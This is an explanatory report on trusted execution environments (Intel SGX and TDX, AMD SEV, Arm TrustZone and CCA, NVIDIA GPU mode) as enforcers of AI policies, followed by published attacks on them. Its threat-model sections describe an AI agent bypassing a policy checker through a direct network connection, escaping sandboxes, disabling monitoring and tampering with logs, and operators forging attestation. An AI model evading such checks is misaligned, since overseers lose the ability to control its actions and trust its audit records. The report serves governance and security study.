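# Trusted execution environments for enforcing AI policies, and the problem of making their use mandatory

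## What it means to enforce an AI policy with protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory and running code the processor shields from other software on the machine, including the operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm build versions of it into their processors under names such as SGX, SEV and TrustZone. Cloud companies sell it as "confidential computing", which lets a customer run a program on a rented server without the server's owner being able to read the customer's data. Researchers in AI governance have proposed putting the code that enforces a rule on an AI system inside a TEE, so that neither the system nor the company running it can bypass the rule.

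### The layers of a computer

A server starts up in stages, which Gloria Z (2026) describes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Code etched into the processor runs first and starts the firmware, which sets up the memory and attached devices. The firmware then starts a bootloader, which finds and loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Cloud servers usually also run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Applications, including any AI agent, run on top of these layers with the fewest privileges.

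Each layer can normally read the memory of the layers above it, because it allocates that memory. The kernel keeps the tables that assign physical memory to applications, the hypervisor does the same for whole virtual machines, and an ordinary processor doesn't stop either from reading what it has assigned. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, a study for the United States Air Force, already described operating systems that ran with memory protection suspended because they had to reach all of memory to do their work. On an ordinary processor, whoever controls the kernel or the hypervisor can therefore copy the keys, rewrite the rules or edit the log of a program that checks an AI system's behaviour.

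A TEE prevents the lower layers from reading some of the machine's memory. Some processors block access to that memory, while others encrypt the data on its way to the memory chips with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor still allots memory, processor time and devices, but it gets only ciphertext if it reads the protected memory. Gloria Z notes that the pattern of accesses stays visible. A TEE that holds part of one program is an enclave, and one that holds an entire virtual machine is a confidential virtual machine. The host is the software that runs the machine outside the TEE, and the operator is the person or organisation that controls the machine.

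A TEE directly protects only the code and data inside it, as Singh, Cobbe and colleagues point out in *Enclaves in the Clouds*. The host can still refuse to run that code. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft that confines AI agents with confidential virtual machines, assume that a hostile host can delay or suspend the protected code and hold up its traffic.

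A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into a TEE. If anyone alters the code before loading it, the hash changes.

Remote attestation gives a distant party a hardware-signed report of a TEE's measurement. The party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the value it expected. The report describes what went into the TEE at the start, and Abdollahi and colleagues warn that it does not prove the software has stayed uncompromised since.

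The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. In Airlock, it includes the processor, its firmware and a complete virtual machine with its own kernel. The smaller the base, the more likely it is that someone can inspect all of it.

### What the policies are

In this report, an AI policy is a rule about what an AI workload may do, which a program can check as the workload runs. The workload is the model or agent plus its tools and supporting software. The policy checker is the code that decides whether to allow a requested action or computation.

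The most familiar kind of rule limits an agent's network access. Microsoft announced a product that does this, Microsoft Execution Containers, at its Build conference in 2026. According to SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents*, a developer declares which files and network resources an agent needs, and the Windows kernel enforces the restriction. Because host software enforces the limit, it is about as secure as Windows.

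A rule may also require a safety filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) puts a wrapper program in a TEE, and the wrapper passes an agent's inputs and outputs through a published filter. Each answer comes with an attestation that contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the answer. The user can confirm that the filter ran without the developer having to reveal the agent. If an answer has no attestation, the user can't tell whether the filter ran, so the scheme protects only users who insist on one.

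*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) gives a worked example of an audit log. It describes a test environment, also called KNOX, modelled on the "regulatory sandboxes" that the European Union's AI Act calls for. Before an agent acts, a checker compares the action with a list of what the task permits and records both the action and the verdict. Regulators in several countries can each verify that record without having to trust one another or the company.

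A decryption key can serve as a licence to run a model. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, describes how the owner of an encrypted model can keep the decryption keys in separate secure hardware. The owner's system releases them to a TEE only after attestation shows that its hardware and software match an approved configuration.

The last kind of rule caps computation, and hiding even a small share of it matters a great deal. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, for a total of 10^19. If the operator hides one per cent of that, or 10^17 operations per second, the hidden share reaches 10^24 operations in ten million seconds, which is 116 days (Gloria Z rounds it to 100). MIRI's proposed treaty on AI development sets its "strict threshold" at 10^24 operations.

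These rules differ in what must pass through the checker. A network limit requires checking every outgoing connection from one agent. A licence may require checking only a single event, the decryption of the model. A cap requires checking every computation on every chip that could contribute to the total, including chips in buildings the checker has no connection to.

Running AI models inside a TEE does not by itself enforce a policy. Duddu and colleagues say that this is insufficient without mechanisms for compliance. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of existing confidential virtual machines, which protect each program separately and provide no guarantees about trust between the parties whose agents and tools work together. Singh and colleagues mention enclaves that end up protecting malware, and a TEE would likewise protect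 an AI workload from inspection even if it broke every rule.

### The reference monitor

Computer security had a standard for checkers of this kind long before anyone wanted to apply one to AI. In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs on it. The existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did little to stop a malicious user with legitimate access from writing programs that attacked its controls. An AI agent that can write and run code on its operator's server is in much the same position as such a user.

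Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the summary volume of the Air Force study, proposed a reference monitor. It validates every attempt by any program to use a program, a file or a device against a list of authorised uses. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

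If a designer exempts some programs from the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked, Anderson argued, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Exempting a maintenance tool or a system service therefore increases the amount of code that everyone has to trust.

Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell HIS 635 computer. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which amounts to a simple reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far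 too many to verify. It was not tamper-resistant either, since testers had already broken into it several times.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned the demand for constant invocation into a general design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Remembered decisions are suspect because a program may have lost its permission since the last check.

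"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes protection as a wall around an object, with a guard at the door. Its hardware example is a register, like Honeywell's, that sits on the only path between processor and memory, so a program cannot bypass it. A TEE instead protects the code that enforces the policy. Nobody can tamper with or replace that code, but whether the object can be reached without going through it depends on how the rest of the system is built.

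A TEE can make a policy checker resistant to tampering, but it does not by itself make the workload use the checker. It also does not guarantee that Anderson's size requirement is met. A designer can keep an enclave small, but a confidential virtual machine normally includes a whole kernel, and Singh and colleagues observe that assurance generally falls as the code inside a TEE grows.

### One file, one address

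In the example used from here on, an AI agent runs as an ordinary program on a company's server. It has access to a folder of files and can run commands. A policy checker runs in a TEE on the same server. The agent tries to send one of the files, a list of customers, to an address outside the company that the policy does not permit.

On the intended route, the agent hands the file and the address to the checker. The checker looks up the address, refuses the request and writes an entry in its log. The TEE earns its place here. An intruder who controls the operating system still cannot add the address to the list of permitted ones, or change the log while it is in protected memory. (A log on the server's disk needs protection of its own, as Abdollahi and colleagues say of stored data in general.)

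But the agent can also request a network connection from the operating system, as any program can, and send the file directly through the network card. The checker remains intact and its measurement matches the expected one, so a remote auditor who requests an attestation receives a valid one. The log contains no violation because no request reached the checker. Gloria Z states that the presence of a program does not guarantee that it runs.

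Who would take the direct route matters, because three different parties might, and TEEs offer very different protection against each.

One is the AI process, which may act on hostile instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection) or pursue a goal of its own. The usual remedy is a sandbox, in which host software denies the agent a direct network connection. Abdollahi and colleagues do not think this is enough, citing reports of agents that escaped from containers and virtual machines, and audits that found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. Duddu and colleagues cite the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case of agents making unauthorised tool calls and system calls. A TEE would prevent such an agent from tampering with the log, but it would not close a direct network connection, which the agent could use to bypass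 the checker without attacking it.

The host software is another possible adversary, either because the operator has configured it to cheat or because the agent has escaped its sandbox and taken it over. Engineers designed TEEs to defend against this adversary, and protecting the checker's memory is most useful here. But the host still controls what surrounds the checker. It can discard the agent's request before it reaches the checker, or send the file on its own. It can also start a second virtual machine with a copy of the agent and no checker, which Gloria Z calls "the gaping hole in this plan". If that second machine is also a TEE, the checker cannot look inside it. Airlock's threat model goes further than most and allows the agent and host to collude. KNOX also treats the host as untrusted, but its adversary acts only through the outside material that the agent reads.

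The third party is the operator with physical access, who can attach equipment to the wires between processor and memory. Memory encryption gives some protection against this, but sources disagree about how much. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a digital-asset company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. Airlock and KNOX both exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. Gloria Z expects that a state trying to evade a treaty could extract keys from the memory bus fairly easily.

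Whether the operator counts as an adversary depends on whose policy it is. A company that wants to restrain its own agent has good reason to route the agent's traffic through the checker and leave the hardware alone. A regulator that wants to restrain the company can't assume the company will do either. Confidential computing developed around customers who put their programs into a TEE because they wanted the protection, but a company under a policy it dislikes has an incentive to avoid the TEE. The "Trusted Computing" schemes of the early 2000s are a precedent for this conflict. Singh and colleagues recall that they were controversial because they let vendors control what people could do on their own machines. In the example, an operator who resents the policy can evade it without opening the server's case, by copying the agent and the customer list to a server without a checker.

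## What SGX, SEV and TrustZone isolate

Intel SGX protects a piece of one program, AMD SEV protects a whole virtual machine, and Arm TrustZone splits a chip and its devices into two parts. In the customer-list example, the choice of design determines how much other software shares the protected area with the policy checker, and whether that software includes the agent.

### Intel SGX

Intel designed SGX (Software Guard Extensions) for programs, such as banking programs, that must keep a secret on a machine whose other software they cannot trust. *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, an early paper by McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues at Intel, describes SGX as 17 new instructions and a new processor mode. An enclave is a range of addresses inside an ordinary application, and the rest of the application runs outside it under the usual operating system. *Intel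 SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes the intended setting as a computer on which all the privileged software, including the kernel and the hypervisor, may be malicious.

During start-up, the firmware reserves a region of main memory by setting registers in the processor. That region contains the enclave page cache, which holds the code and data of all the machine's enclaves in 4-kilobyte pages. If a graphics card or another device tries to access the region directly, the processor treats the attempt as a reference to nonexistent memory.

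The operating system still decides which page goes to which enclave, so SGX can't rely on the operating system's tables. Instead, the processor keeps its own record, the enclave page cache map, which software cannot access directly. Each page has one entry, which records the enclave that owns the page, the address at which that enclave may use it, and the permissions to read, write or execute it.

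When a program uses an address, the processor translates it with the operating system's tables and then checks the map. The processor allows access to an enclave page only if it is in enclave mode, the page belongs to the running enclave, and the program used the address that the map gives for that page. A program outside the enclave that tries to read the page gets a dummy value.

The condition about addresses is needed because the operating system controls address translation. Suppose the checker keeps permitted destinations on one page and forbidden destinations on another. An operating system that could swap the two pages would reverse the policy without reading or writing either. Under SGX the swap fails because each page can be accessed only at its assigned address.

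These checks work inside the processor package. When enclave data moves from the processor's caches to the memory chips, a separate unit called the memory encryption engine encrypts it and adds a code that reveals tampering. In the design that McKeen and colleagues describe, someone who attaches a probe to the memory gets ciphertext, and the processor detects data that an attacker has altered or replaced with an older copy. When space runs short, the operating system may move enclave pages to ordinary memory or disk. The processor encrypts those pages too and keeps version counters so that the operating system cannot return a stale copy.

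The measurement comes from the way software builds an enclave, which takes four instructions:

1. ECREATE turns a free page into the enclave's control structure. It sets the enclave's address range and its attributes, including whether a debugger may look inside.
2. EADD copies a page from ordinary memory into the enclave. It enters the page's address, type and permissions in a log, but not the page's contents.
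3. EEXTEND adds the contents to the log, 256 bytes at a time, so a full page takes sixteen calls.
4. EINIT closes the log. The processor compares the result with a value that the enclave's author has signed, and programs can enter the enclave only if the two match.

The log can be long, so the processor stores only a hash of it, called the measurement. The log has to be detailed because the untrusted operating system builds the enclave. If the operating system alters a page, loads two pages at the same address or leaves part of the enclave unmeasured, the hash will differ from the one the enclave's author expected.

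Until EINIT, the code sits in ordinary memory where anyone can inspect it. A regulator can therefore read the checker before trusting it, but the initial code cannot contain secrets, so the checker has to receive its keys after it has proved its identity. The regulator would need to check the enclave's attributes as well as its hash, because the operator can step through a debug enclave and examine it.

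An enclave can be small enough to meet Anderson's size requirement, but it has no network card or disk of its own, so the operating system outside still sends and receives every packet. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a confidential-computing platform for AI, attributes SGX's limited adoption to difficult development, poor compatibility with existing software, and slow performance. Designs that protect a whole virtual machine avoid much of the rewriting that existing software needs to run in an enclave.

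### AMD SEV

AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016 for cloud servers. It encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key from a hardware random number generator.

A virtual machine that encrypted all its memory could not communicate, because network cards and disks need data they can read. The guest (the operating system inside the virtual machine) therefore marks each page of its memory as private or shared, using one bit in its page tables. It puts outgoing data in a shared page, where the host can read it. In the white paper that introduced the third version of SEV, AMD (2020) advises customers to protect this traffic with a protocol such as HTTPS and to encrypt their disks, because SEV protects data only while it is in use.

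The first version of SEV left the processor's registers exposed. When a virtual machine returns control to the hypervisor, the registers still contain the data the virtual machine was using, which could include a password or a key. SEV-ES (Encrypted State), which AMD added in 2017, encrypts the registers at each handover.

Both versions assume that the hypervisor may have security flaws but is not malicious. Encryption hides the guest's memory but does not stop a malicious hypervisor from writing to it. If the company removed an address from the checker's permitted list, a hypervisor that had saved the encrypted page beforehand could restore it, and the address would be permitted again. This replay attack does not require the key, although AMD notes that it works better if the attacker knows what the data was. The hypervisor could also overwrite a page with junk, or map two of the guest's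 pages to the same physical memory so that writing to one corrupted the other.

SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), the third version, addresses these attacks with the rule that if a virtual machine can read a private page, it must read the value it last wrote there. The processor enforces the rule with the reverse map table, which records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page of memory that virtual machines may use. The owner may be the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine, or AMD's secure processor, a component that manages the protected machines. Only the owner can write to the page.

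If the hypervisor tries to restore the old permitted list, the processor translates the address, looks up the physical page in the table, finds that it belongs to the checker's virtual machine and blocks the write. The processor skips this lookup when the hypervisor reads a page, because encryption already protects the contents. Software cannot write to the table directly, and the hypervisor needs a special instruction to assign a page or take one back.

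According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*, the table is meant to keep a one-to-one mapping between physical addresses and the guest's addresses. By itself, the table ensures that each physical page has only one guest address. Ensuring that each guest address has only one physical page takes more work, because the hypervisor could assign a second physical page to a guest address already in use and switch between the two. The guest would then find some of its writes missing.

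AMD's solution requires the guest to accept each page before using it. When the hypervisor assigns a page, the processor marks the new entry as not validated, and only the guest can change that mark. If the hypervisor later substitutes another page at the same address, that page's entry is still marked as not validated, so the guest's next access raises an exception. Because the guest has already accepted a page at that address, it can treat the exception as evidence of an attack. This works only if the guest never accepts the same address twice. The simplest way to ensure this is for the guest to accept all of its memory at start-up and none afterward.

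SEV applies the same principle of measurement as SGX to a larger object, the virtual machine. At launch, the secure processor hashes the virtual machine's initial pages, along with their addresses and types, to produce the launch digest. AMD expects these pages to contain things like boot code, which must itself check whatever it loads next. SEV and SEV-ES could attest only during launch, but a guest under SEV-SNP can request a signed report at any time.

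SEV-SNP's trusted computing base includes AMD's chip and firmware and everything inside the virtual machine. SEV-SNP treats everything else as hostile, including the host's boot firmware and device drivers, and other virtual machines. It does not protect against a hypervisor refusing to run the guest or against attacks on the memory bus while the machine is running, and AMD leaves most side channels (leaks through timing or access patterns) for software developers to address. The host can also work out which program a guest is running, which AMD doesn't prevent because it considers the data usually more sensitive than the code. In a disclaimer on the white paper, AMD describes the whole design as a set of goals that it does not guarantee to achieve.

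A company could put the agent and the checker from the example into one confidential virtual machine, so that the operator's hypervisor could not read either. But SEV does not protect programs inside the virtual machine from each other, so an agent that took over the guest's kernel would control the checker too. SEV-SNP partly addresses this by letting a guest divide itself into four privilege levels, each with its own permissions for each memory page.

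The operator can also have a legitimate way through the boundary. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage cloud software, can run a command inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user. Memory encryption doesn't protect against this, because the command runs inside the boundary. Their system, ENCLAVEX, addresses this by giving keys only to an application that has proved its own identity and by disabling the guest kernel's functions for dumping memory.

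### Arm TrustZone

TrustZone predates SGX and SEV and had a different purpose. Arm added it in 2004 to its application processors, the kind found in phones. It divides the machine into a normal world, which runs the everyday operating system and its applications, and a secure world, which runs a small kernel and a few services such as key management. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), an introductory guide, explains that the normal world's software is too large and complicated to secure well, so the sensitive parts run separately.

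The processor runs in either the secure world or the normal world, and the non-secure (NS) bit records which. The processor sends this bit along the buses to memory and devices with each access (Pinto and Santos, 2019, *Demystifying Arm TrustZone*). The bit works like an extra digit in the address, so location 8000 in the secure world and location 8000 in the normal world are different places. Secure-world software can reach both, but normal-world software cannot address the secure one.

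TrustZone relies on components outside the processor to enforce isolation. The interconnect, which carries traffic between the parts of a chip, can reject a normal-world request for a secure device. For main memory, a controller divides the address space into secure and normal regions, and only secure-world software can configure the controller. Pinto and Santos stress that the controllers for memory and for devices are optional parts of the specification. The Versatile Express development platform, for example, could not divide its main memory. Chips that support TrustZone may therefore give very different protection.

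Many graphics processors and other devices that read memory directly do not indicate whether they are acting for the secure or the normal world, so the chip's designer has to fix their status in the wiring or add hardware that supplies this information. If the designer gave a graphics processor secure status and let normal-world software program it, that software could use it to read secure memory.

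TrustZone's basic design separates the secure world from the normal world by controlling access. It does not require the chip to encrypt memory, so someone who can read the memory chips directly may find the secure world's data unencrypted. Arm warns that memory outside the main chip is easier to read or modify than memory on it, and advises designers to choose carefully which data they store off the chip. TrustZone also has no counterpart to SGX's build sequence, in which the processor measures a program for a signed report. A phone maker that wants remote attestation has to build it from secure-world software and a key in the device.

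The software in TrustZone's secure world usually belongs to the device manufacturer. Pinto and Santos report that for nearly ten years manufacturers used TrustZone mostly for proprietary services, and that developers often had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn how it worked. They add that some development boards started directly in the normal world, which kept outsiders from installing secure code. SGX and SEV let customers load protected programs of their own choosing, but a regulator who wanted a checker in a phone's secure world would need the cooperation of the phone's manufacturer.

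In other respects, TrustZone comes closer to what policy enforcement needs than the Intel and AMD designs do. The secure world has power over the normal one, and a designer can give it sole access to a device. If the only network card belonged to the secure world, the agent in the example could not send the customer list by itself. Pinto and Santos describe a car system by Korea University and Hyundai that comes close to this. Its entertainment software runs in the normal world, all devices belong to the secure world, and a monitor mediates access to them. The arrangement slowed arithmetic by no more than 1 per cent and system calls by no more than 5 per cent. A chip can also prioritise the secure world's interrupts, which makes it harder for the normal world to deprive the secure world of processor time, a protection that neither SGX nor SEV offers.

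### The newer designs and what is on sale

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) treat the host as untrusted, as SGX does, but protect whole virtual machines, much as SEV-SNP does. Each protected machine has its own key. A software module from Intel runs in a special processor mode between the hypervisor and the protected machines, and the hypervisor must go through that module to create, run or delete a protected machine. Schambach and colleagues describe how TDX still uses SGX for attestation: a TDX machine gets its attestation report from the module and passes it to an SGX enclave on the host, which signs it.

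Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds protected virtual machines, called realms, to TrustZone's two worlds. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, describes the result as isolation between four worlds: normal, secure, realm, and a root world for the firmware that controls the others. The system can move memory pages between worlds as it runs. Secure-world software cannot reach realm memory, so a cloud customer does not have to trust whatever the manufacturer has installed in the secure world.

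Intel stopped supporting SGX on desktop and laptop processors with the eleventh generation of its Core line, but still sells it in its Xeon server processors. A policy that depended on SGX therefore could not be enforced on a new personal computer. Intel first offered TDX on some fourth-generation Xeons and has offered it widely since the fifth generation. AMD has sold SEV-SNP since March 2021, when it released its EPYC 7003 server processors. TrustZone is common in phones and embedded devices. CCA depends on an extension that is optional for makers of newer Arm chips, so a buyer has to check the individual product.

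A 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, cited by Forough and colleagues, found that 18 per cent of organisations were using confidential computing in production and 57 per cent were piloting or testing it.

### Extending the boundary to the GPU

All these designs protect programs on the main processor (CPU), but large AI models do most of their work on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. When a program in a CPU enclave uses an ordinary GPU, the model's weights, the user's text and the intermediate results leave the enclave over a link called PCIe. Forough and colleagues note that CPU-based TEEs can use a GPU but cannot protect the data in its memory. A hostile host could therefore read or alter a model even if the CPU program meant to govern that model remained intact.

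NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode with the H100 GPU. It works with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which contains the GPU's driver. Schambach and colleagues describe how the two connect. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report, which confirms that NVIDIA made the GPU and that the mode is on. The two sides also agree on an encryption key. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a buffer that the host can read, and the GPU copies and decrypts it. Results return the same way. The host can't make sense of the encrypted data in the buffer, and it can't read the weights on the GPU because the GPU blocks access to its memory and registers from the PCIe link.

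The operator controls whether this protection is active. A host administrator sets the mode with NVIDIA's tools before the virtual machine starts, and the GPU has to reset for the change to take effect. A customer inside the virtual machine can't turn the mode on, but can ask for the signed report and refuse to send data if the mode is off. The GPU still runs AI models with the mode off, and runs them faster.

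In the first releases for the H100, the boundary could include only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode for eight-GPU servers of the same generation, Hopper, but it leaves traffic on the direct links between the GPUs unencrypted. For the next generation, Blackwell, NVIDIA advertises encryption on those links as well. Sources that describe a one-GPU limit are therefore out of date. The number of GPUs matters for AI policy because the largest models do not fit on one GPU, and training them takes thousands.

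NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a data centre can combine Hopper or Blackwell GPUs with CPU TEEs so that a company can run someone else's model without seeing its weights. The design does not protect against flaws in the application or against an operator who refuses to run it. It also leaves applications to secure their own network connections and storage. Schambach and colleagues also mention the protection built into the AI processors of Graphcore, a British chip company.

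### What protection costs in speed

Schambach and colleagues measured the overhead on a server with two Intel Xeon 6900-series processors and one NVIDIA H200 NVL GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, in an ordinary virtual machine with the GPU's confidential mode off, and again in a TDX virtual machine with the mode on. They mainly varied the batch size, the number of requests the GPU handles together.

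When requests and answers were 128 tokens (pieces of words) each, throughput differed by 62.8 per cent for single requests and 35.0 per cent for batches of 64. The time between tokens rose by 35.2 to 73.9 per cent. The delay before the first token, measured on single requests, rose by 38.3 per cent for the shortest inputs (32 tokens) and 11.2 per cent for the longest (1,024 tokens).

The unprotected system was probably 62.8 per cent faster than the protected one. On that reading, protection reduced throughput by about 39 per cent for single requests and 26 per cent for the largest batches. If protection had instead cut throughput by 62.8 per cent, each token would have taken about 2.7 times as long, which doesn't fit a rise of 73.9 per cent.

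ENCLAVEX's layer, which protects one application inside the confidential virtual machine, added no measurable delay, so Schambach and colleagues call its overhead negligible. But their baseline machine already had TDX and the GPU's confidential mode switched on. An operator deciding whether to use protected hardware at all must also consider the larger overhead of those two features.

Larger batches probably do better because more requests share the fixed overhead of each exchange between CPU and GPU. A larger model might also do better because it spends more time calculating for each exchange, though needing several GPUs could cancel the gain. Forough and colleagues still list the performance of GPU TEEs on large language models as an open problem. The purely cryptographic alternatives, which compute on encrypted data or split the computation between parties who do not trust one another,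 are far slower. Forough and colleagues estimate their overhead at 100 to 10,000 times that of ordinary computation.

A slowdown of this size gives a company that dislikes a policy another reason to leave the protection off. At the slowdown measured for large batches, an operator with 10,000 protected GPUs would need about 3,500 more to match the output of 10,000 unprotected ones.

### The designs compared

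None of these designs ensures that the protected code or its inputs are correct. If the checker's author mistypes a permitted address, the checker will still have a valid measurement and will enforce the mistake. A checker that gets a file's name from the host has only the information the host supplied, so an agent may get the customer list past a name-based rule by renaming it.

| Design | Unit protected | Adversary assumed | Trusted computing base | Remote attestation | Excluded |
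|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | All host software; probes on the memory chips | Processor, Intel's attestation software, code in the enclave | Yes, covering the enclave's initial pages | Availability; correctness of the code; input and output through the host; side channels |
| AMD SEV and SEV-ES | Virtual machine | A host with security flaws but no hostile intent | AMD's chip and firmware, the whole virtual machine | At launch only | As for SGX, and also replay and remapping of memory |
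| AMD SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | Hostile host software and devices | AMD's chip and firmware, the whole virtual machine | Yes, at any time | Availability; correctness of the code; shared memory and network traffic; most side channels; attacks on the memory bus of a running machine |
| Arm TrustZone | One of two worlds on a chip | Software in the normal world | Processor, memory and device controllers, all secure-world software | Not in the basic design | Correctness of secure-world software; input from the normal world; side channels; direct reading of unencrypted memory |
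| Intel TDX | Virtual machine | Hostile host software | Processor, Intel's TDX module and signing enclave, the whole virtual machine | Yes | Availability; correctness of the code; shared memory and network traffic; side channels |
| Arm CCA | Virtual machine (realm) | Hostile host software; software in the secure world | Processor, root-world firmware, the software that manages realms, the whole realm | Yes | Availability; correctness of the code; input and output through the host; side channels |
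| NVIDIA confidential computing mode | GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine | Hostile host software; eavesdropping on the PCIe link | GPU and its firmware, NVIDIA's driver, the CPU's TEE | Yes, separately for the GPU and the virtual machine | Availability; correctness of the application; network and storage; side channels |

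## How the isolation has been broken

Since 2025, researchers have broken SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX with software attacks that the designs were supposed to stop and with cheap versions of physical attacks that the designs don't claim to stop. An outsider can read a policy checker's keys if it loses confidentiality, and can rewrite its list of permitted addresses if it loses integrity. Forged attestation does the most damage to enforcement, because an operator could run the agent from the customer-list example without a checker and still send the auditor a valid report of one.

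### Side channels

Researchers have found many side-channel leaks in SGX. In 2018 Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, an attack that used only software to read enclave memory and extract the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel responded with updates to microcode, the instructions inside the processor that a manufacturer can change after sale. In 2020 Cerdeira and colleagues surveyed TrustZone systems from Qualcomm, Huawei and three other suppliers and found critical vulnerabilities across them. Many were ordinary programming errors in secure-world software.

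The early attacks on SEV exploited gaps that AMD later closed, such as the unencrypted registers and the hypervisor's power to remap pages. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) lists a second group that still works against some applications under SEV-SNP. These attacks rely on the hypervisor's ability to read encrypted memory. It can't decrypt the data, but it can detect when the same ciphertext reappears, which is sometimes enough to work out the data. Two of the attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, recovered the weights of neural networks and their users' inputs. AMD has since added an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory.

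Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google found another leak, Skyfall. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a hypervisor can use it to read data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. The team recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To get the key, they altered the machine's kernel to pause at the right moment, although they say a real attacker could use an existing tool instead. AMD lists a microcode fix dated August 2026 and planned to send server makers the accompanying firmware in November.

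An AI agent that runs as an ordinary program can attempt fewer of these attacks, because most require control of the hypervisor. But in November 2026 Google Cloud warned of three flaws in AMD's Turin server processors that could expose one process's data to another process in the same virtual machine. The fix is to patch the operating system and then stop and restart the virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). If a company runs its agent and its checker in one confidential virtual machine, the agent might exploit such a flaw to read the checker's memory. This would not let the agent change the checker's verdicts, but it could forge approvals if it obtained the key that signs them.

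### Attacks by the host's software

SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a hostile host, so an attack that needs only the host's software is a failure by AMD's own standard. ETH Zurich disclosed one such attack, Fabricked, in April 2026. It defeats the reverse map table, which records the owner of each page of memory, before the table is ready for use.

AMD's secure processor fills in the table when the server starts. Its writes travel to main memory over a network inside the chip, and the motherboard's firmware configures part of that network. The firmware is then supposed to have the secure processor lock the settings. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted, because motherboard makers and cloud companies control it, but the secure processor never checked that the settings were locked. Malicious firmware could leave them unlocked and divert the writes meant for the table. SEV-SNP would then report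 a normal start, even though the hypervisor could alter the table.

Schlüter and colleagues found a second fault that made this possible. When routing the secure processor's memory traffic, the chip's network gave its rules for devices priority over its rules for memory. They couldn't tell whether this was a hardware bug or a deliberate choice, because the details are proprietary. They argue that the attack becomes infeasible if the secure processor makes sure the settings are locked and then rebuilds its own map of memory.

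Schlüter and colleagues used the flaw in two ways. First, they switched a running virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read and write all of its memory. All 1,006 runs eventually succeeded, after an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds, and the longest took 21 tries. The virtual machine cannot detect the failed tries or the final success. Second, they replaced the measurement of a malicious virtual machine with that of a harmless one, which made its attestation report look correct every time.

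The debug attack happens after the virtual machine has proved its identity. In the customer-list example, the operator could start the genuine checker, let the auditor verify it, and then add the forbidden address to the permitted list in memory. The auditor's report would have been accurate when signed, but it would not reflect this change.

The ETH team told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-54510 and rated its severity 5.9 out of 10 in a security bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. The bulletin describes a possible loss of guest integrity and scores the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers had shown that the host could read all of a guest's memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (2026) reports that AMD issued patches for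 its Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The researchers had confirmed the attack only on Zen 5.

A patch helps a regulator less than it helps a cloud customer, because the operator installs it. An operator who wanted to evade a policy could keep the old firmware, so an auditor would have to refuse reports from machines without the fix. Disclosure is also difficult, as Schlüter and colleagues mention, because cloud providers must learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can patch it, yet in this threat model the cloud provider may be the attacker. In this case the team told only AMD and left further disclosure to the company.

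Fabricked was the second of three published attacks on how the same table is set up, all within little more than a year. The first, *RMPocalypse* (2025), needed a single write to the table and affected every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack could extract all of a virtual machine's secrets with a 100 per cent success rate. AMD again rated the severity at 5.9 and described the flaw as a race condition, an error in the timing of two operations.

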